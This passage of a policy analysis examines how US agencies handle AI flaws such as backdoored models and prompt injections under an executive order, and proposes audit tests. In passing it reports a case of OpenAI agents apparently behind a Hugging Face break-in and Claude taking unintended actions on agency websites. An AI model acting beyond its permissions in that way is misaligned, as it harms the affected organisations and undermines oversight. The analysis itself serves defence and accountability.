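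For malicious files and stolen keys, the existing centers are probably good enough. A hospital can get a malicious file's hash from the health sector's ISAC or AIS, and a new center would only duplicate it. The case for an AI-ISAC is stronger for backdoors and prompt injections, because the developer may be the only one who can examine the model, while the evidence of an attack may be in a hospital's logs or a benefits office's mail system. The forum does not include hospitals or benefits offices, and a center for one sector would not normally include all three kinds of organisation. A formal link between the forum, CISA and the existing centers might fill this gap sooner than an AI-ISAC, which existed only as a memo for at least its first seven months.

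Meanwhile, the government has created other bodies with overlapping purposes. In July, CISA set up a framework called ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing with critical infrastructure companies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Gold Eagle began work the same month, though it mainly handles vulnerabilities rather than signs of compromise. By November, the White House also had an AI task force that did not include CISA, and experts said it could have trouble working with infrastructure companies as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A company that finds a strange prompt in its logs could reasonably wonder which body to contact, but CISA remains the safest choice because of the legal protection.

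### Why companies hold back

Experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better sharing of threat information as one of 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts considered uncertainty over liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Renewing the 2015 act for ten years would remove some of that uncertainty, but a company that fears a lawsuit over the underlying leak would still have a reason not to share information about it.

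Protecting trade secrets while sharing indicators is harder for AI vendors than for most software companies. To explain how a prompt injection got through, a vendor may have to reveal its assistant's standing instructions, which model it uses and how its filters work. The act preserves the legal status of trade secrets that a company gives the government, but this helps little if the indicator also goes to a competitor, which would then know those details.

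Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they give it. The act resolves some of these questions for cyber threat indicators. But the forum's agreement also covers matters such as chemical and biological threats, and information about a model's knowledge of chemistry is probably not a cyber threat indicator.

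Companies have good reason to limit what they share to protect users' privacy, but they seldom need to withhold everything. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, and a company that passed whole conversations to CISA would betray their trust even if it broke no law. Usually it can send only the malicious instruction, the receiving address and a description of what the model did. If an attack depends on a long conversation, staff may be able to rewrite the private parts and check that the attack still works.

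The risk of teaching attackers depends on the indicator. An attacker can't use the hash of a malicious file to break into a hospital, but can copy a working prompt injection into another letter. A backdoor trigger will work for anyone who knows it until every office has stopped using the model. This is a reason to restrict who receives such indicators rather than withhold them from everyone. The department could send the trigger as TLP:AMBER+STRICT to organisations it knows run the model, and publish only the model's name and hash with a warning to stop using it. If attackers are already using the trigger widely, the department should publish it, because secrecy then protects few people.

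The argument for sharing indicators is that attackers reuse methods that work. In a November letter, 35 business groups argued that defenders have to share information faster because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The groups have an interest in the matter, since they want legal protection for their members, but the July break-in at Hugging Face supports their argument. Hugging Face and OpenAI both found the same outside account, which is an ordinary indicator that fits into STIX. If the companies had shared it when they first noticed it, OpenAI might have learned sooner that its own agents were responsible.

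The administration is still relying on persuasion to get companies to share threat information. On December 7 the White House told regulators to review their policies and find lawful ways to encourage more voluntary sharing, according to Geller's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026). In May, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said he wanted sharing to be fast and to go "in both directions", according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026).

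Companies have more reason to share AI indicators if they get useful information in return, but Daniel told Roll Call that CISA is issuing fewer alerts because of cuts in staff and money. Meserole recommended that channels for AI threats focus on information recipients can act on rather than on volume. A hospital would learn more from one timely warning about a model it has installed than from a feed of AI indicators that it has no staff to read.

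## Checking whether the agencies have carried out the order

The three officials named in section 5(b) had until November 1, 2025 to act, but they did not have to publish anything. Nobody can sue them for missing the deadline, because the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Checking therefore falls to inspectors general (the departments' own independent auditors), the GAO, congressional committees and the White House. The instruction to "incorporate management" of AI flaws is too vague to audit directly, so an inspector would first have to break it into questions they could answer from documents or figures.

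### Four tests

| Test | What would settle it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures name AI systems | A dated vulnerability or incident procedure that tells staff what to do about a flaw in an AI system | A general policy on responsible use of AI |
| Staff track AI incidents as such | A list of AI incidents from the department's ordinary incident database, with dates and outcomes | A count of all incidents |
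| Staff send and receive AI indicators | Logs that show an AI indicator leaving one department and a search for it in another | A total of indicators sent |
| The three departments coordinate on AI flaws | Minutes, case records or an exercise report with staff from all three | A joint press release |

A procedure written in 2026 can show that a department complies now, but only the version in force on November 1, 2025 can show that the department met the deadline. Inspectors should also note which flaws the procedure covers. Instructions for patching Langflow are enough only if section 5(b) covers only coding errors. Otherwise, staff also need instructions for what to do when an AI assistant obeys a hidden sentence in a claimant's letter.

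The order exempts national security systems, so inspectors need to know which systems it covers. The White House's NSPM-12 should help, because it requires each agency to count its national security systems and its other systems every year.

Pulling incident records at random would be a poor way to find AI cases. If one incident in 200 involved an AI system, the chance of finding none in 100 records would be

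0.995^100 ≈ 61%

An inspector would do better to start from known cases. In October 2026 Anthropic told several federal agencies that Claude had taken unintended actions on their websites. The inspector could get the agencies' names, ask CISA for its records, and see whether searching them for AI incidents finds these cases. In those cases an AI system caused the harm, so the inspector should also test a case in which an attacker manipulates an agency's own system. The benefits office could report the claimant's letter as an exercise, and someone at CISA could try to find the report three months later without knowing its number.

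Inspectors could also run an exercise to test coordination. They could give CISA an invented file hash and an invented trigger phrase, then time how long staff at the other two departments take to search for each. The phrase would be a better test of coordination because somebody has to read it and decide what to do, whereas the hash would mostly test the existing automatic feed.

### The public evidence

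The ratings below are based on presidential orders, published guidance, GAO documents and news coverage. "Not shown" means that these sources don't establish whether the department did what was required, not that it failed to. An inspector general's report, a budget justification or testimony could change any of the ratings.

| Test | Homeland Security | Defense | Director of National Intelligence |
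|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures name AI systems | Partly shown | Shown for vulnerabilities, partly for compromises | Not shown |
| Staff track AI incidents as such | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Staff send and receive AI indicators | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| The departments coordinate on AI flaws | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown |

The deadline fell during a partial shutdown of the federal government, a month after the 2015 information-sharing law had lapsed. The law firm Covington's review of federal cybersecurity policy from August to October 2025 covered both the shutdown and the lapse, but not section 5(b). This omission is weak evidence that the agencies didn't act, since a law firm writes about what affects its clients and this clause binds only the government. The shutdown could excuse some delay, because the order is subject to the availability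 of funds, but the departments had nearly four months to work on it before the shutdown began.

### Homeland Security

The KEV catalog is the best evidence that Homeland Security manages AI software vulnerabilities through its existing process, but its first AI entry came a month before Trump signed the order. All of the AI entries are ordinary coding errors, so the catalog does not show how CISA would handle a backdoored model.

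CISA's AI playbook of January 2025 is the closest thing to a written procedure for handling compromises of AI systems. But it predates the order and is a voluntary guide for partners, not an instruction to CISA's analysts or to civilian agencies.

It is unclear whether CISA can tell AI incidents from other incidents. None of the four categories on its November 2026 reporting form is specific to AI. CISA's staff may add an AI label when a report arrives, and an inspector could find out in an afternoon whether they do. Published figures for CISA's automatic sharing system also do not separate AI indicators from others.

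Coordination with Defense is easier to see. CISA and the NSA have published joint guidance on AI security, and the White House told the Treasury to consult both when it set up Gold Eagle. The Director of National Intelligence is not on the list of officials to consult.

GAO's related work does not establish whether the agencies have carried out the order. By July 2026, GAO had 39 open priority recommendations for Homeland Security. Acting on them would, among other things, help CISA give agencies the information they need to deal with cybersecurity risks, according to GAO (2026). A separate GAO audit of 13 AI acquisitions at Homeland Security, Defense and two other agencies examined how agencies buy AI, not how they handle its flaws.

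### CISA's staff and budget

CISA's workforce fell 28%, from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk. According to an internal report described by Utility Dive, at least 998 people quit, lost their jobs or transferred, including 65 whom the government forced to move to other agencies. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) puts the loss at more than a third. A count of departures leaves out new arrivals, which may explain part of the difference. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Congress that staffing had fallen further during that year's Homeland Security shutdown, but he gave no number.

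CISA is trying to rebuild. By September 2026, roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance, and Andersen was prioritising operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, describes the hires as a way to restore core teams. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee in June that rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate had confirmed a new director.

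But the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17% for 2026, while the House Appropriations Committee approved $2.7 billion, a cut of about 5%, according to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025). For 2027 the administration wants to cut another $700 million, about a quarter of the House figure. This could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). There may be fewer if some of the posts are already vacant.

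According to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*, the argument for the cuts is that they would return CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and working with infrastructure companies, and remove duplicate advisers and programs. By that reasoning, section 5(b) should be safe from the cuts, because handling flaws and incidents at civilian agencies is central to that mission.

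Critics reply that the losses have already affected that work. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, said the cuts "have weakened our defenses". Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, stressed the need for workforce continuity. Axios lists reduced threat hunting among the effects. ASIS International's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that CISA had laid off almost everyone in the division that manages its partnerships with companies and other governments.

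These staff losses probably matter more for some of the tests than for others. A handful of people could revise a written procedure to cover AI in a few weeks, but finding a compromised model on an agency's network takes skilled threat hunters, and persuading an AI vendor to share what it knows takes someone the vendor trusts. The cuts therefore make it more likely that CISA has procedures it cannot fully use, but they do not show that it ignored the order.

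Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked the GAO in August to study the cuts, because "little is known about the impact" on CISA's programs. Their letter does not mention section 5(b), but they ask how CISA's activities have changed, a question broad enough for the GAO to cover that section. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA's new strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress. If CISA includes AI flaws in that review, the public could know more by late 2027.

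### Defense

Among the three agencies, public evidence of compliance is strongest for the Department of Defense. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is dated July 14, five weeks after the order and three and a half months before the deadline. The guide shows that the department had written guidance on AI in time, but not what the department did between July and November.

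Little of the guide seems to have been written in response to the order. The first version came out in July 2024. The revision history describes the changes in the second as minor administrative edits, the most significant being a list of security controls for assessing AI models. This doesn't count against the department, since section 5(b) requires only that AI be part of existing procedures, and some of that work was already done.

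The guide cites the order once, in a sentence that also cites the department's standing instruction on vulnerability management. That sentence calls for AI models and their infrastructure to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". No test could establish that for a language model, and the guide's procedure is more realistic. The servers or cloud service that host a model need a formal authorisation to operate. The model gets its own security assessment, and the results go into the authorisation file. Staff scan for known flaws, including those with CVE numbers, and fix any rated high or critical. They then retest the model in case the fixes have changed its behaviour. If they cannot fix a flaw, the authorising official can refuse to let the system run, or accept the risk and record the reasons.

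A scan for CVE numbers would work well for a flaw like the one in Langflow. It will usually miss prompt injection, though the guide also calls for testing AI under realistic hostile conditions.

The guide tells teams to monitor models for departures from their trained behaviour, large amounts of junk data meant to influence their outputs, and hostile queries. Teams must review security controls at least once a year and should apply patches when U.S. Cyber Command sends an alert. An official may decide not to monitor an AI system, but must justify the decision in writing. The guide leaves others to decide how often to monitor and how far a model's performance may fall before someone acts.

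The guide covers incidents less fully. Its tables recommend incident training, testing, handling and monitoring for deployed models, but assign the incident response plan only to the underlying infrastructure. They leave out the standard federal control on reporting incidents, though AI systems still have to meet the department's wider security requirements. The guide doesn't cover sharing indicators of compromise, which section 5(b) mentions.

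It is also mostly optional. The department describes it as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each component decide how to carry out the requirements. The guidance does not apply to systems already in use, although components should consider it in their annual reviews. The department-wide AI security policy that Congress required by mid-June 2026 would be better evidence, and an inspector should ask for it first.

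### The Director of National Intelligence

In August 2025, about ten weeks before the deadline, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she was cutting her office's staff by 40% and closing its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Ma writes that the closure leaves a major gap in coordinating cyber intelligence and ends a program of monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies. Ma's report comes from a project that continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress that had recommended strengthening the center, so its assessment of the decision was likely to be unfavorable.

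The center would have been a natural place for the Director's part of the work under section 5(b), since much of that part consists of sending other agencies warnings about attacks on AI. Another part of the office may have taken over the work. An inspector could find out by asking who is now responsible and requesting one warning about an AI system that this person has passed on since November 2025.

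### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is mainly about speeding up the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies. It also set several security tasks, all of which have now fallen due:

| Task | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | September 3 |
| A classified annex | September 3 |
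| A joint strategy with baseline AI security practices | October 3 |
| Standard methods for testing AI systems | October 3 |
| Partnerships with AI companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence | October 3 |

The joint strategy is the document most directly relevant to whether the agencies have coordinated. The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA must write it in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security, so it involves all three officials from section 5(b). But this requirement doesn't prove that they coordinated. White House officials must review the strategy before publication, so the agencies could have met the deadline without the public seeing it.

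NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term anywhere else in its public text. The classified annex may use it, or the drafters may have cut the clause that needed it. NSPM-12 is more useful here because it requires new incident reporting standards for national security systems, including thresholds for when agencies must report. If everyone takes the full time allowed, agencies must update their own incident policies by about December 9, 2026. An inspector could then check whether the thresholds cover a model that gives wrong answers while every server works normally.

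Neither memorandum can show that the departments met the original deadline, because both came seven months after it and deal mainly with systems that section 5(b) excludes.

### Why evidence may be missing

The departments may not have done the work, may have done it under general procedures without calling it AI work, or may have done it and kept it from the public. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an inspector with access to internal records could usually determine which is correct.

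If a department did nothing, nobody there will be able to name the official responsible, it will have no drafts or meeting invitations from before November 2025, and known AI incidents will be missing from its records. A document written hurriedly after the inspector's first call would also suggest inaction, so the inspector should ask for the document's revision history as well as the document.

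If an agency did the work but didn't label it as AI, the inspector should be able to find it by searching for the product name. The inspector can test this with the August 2026 Langflow flaw. An agency that ran Langflow should have a ticket, an upgrade date and a triage report, even if none of them is marked as AI. This may be enough for coding errors, and a special AI label would add paperwork without making anything safer. The inspector should then repeat the search for a prompt injection. It has no product version to look up and often no CVE number, so without some kind of label nobody will find earlier cases or notice that two offices received the same letter containing the injection.

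A classified procedure is harder to check from outside, but an inspector general with the right clearances can confirm that it exists, give its date and say whether it covers AI, without revealing its contents. Congressional committees can ask for the same three facts. The Director of National Intelligence has a better reason to keep a procedure secret than Homeland Security does, because most of Homeland Security's partners in this work have no clearances and could not follow a classified procedure.

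Compliance with the order probably differs by department. Homeland Security probably handles coding errors in AI systems through its general procedures, as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog suggests, but probably has much less in place for flaws in the models themselves. Defense had done a good part of the work on vulnerabilities before the order, but its public guidance does not cover sharing indicators of compromise. The evidence gives no more reason to think that the Director of National Intelligence has acted in secret than that the Director has not acted.

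### Measures that are easy to count

An inspector can quickly count the AI indicators a department has shared, but the count is easy to inflate. CISA, for example, could share a thousand hashes that all belong to repackaged copies of one malicious model.

Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret. A department that reports none may be secure or may not be looking for them, and a sudden rise may only mean that a department has started checking its logs. The number of AI entries in the KEV catalog could double without revealing anything about flaws in the models themselves. Counting documents that mention AI would treat the Defense guide as full compliance, although the order it cites had little effect on its contents.

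More useful measures would be how often another agency found a match for a shared indicator, how long after the first discovery that agency searched for it, and how many compromised AI systems a department found before an outsider told it. These figures are harder to collect, and the government lacks similar ones even for conventional threats. In 2023 the GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director set measures of results for eight programs that share threat information. That recommendation was still open in 2025, according to the GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). The office told the GAO it was developing such measures for a 2026 update to its strategy's implementation plan, which would be a sensible place to add some for AI.
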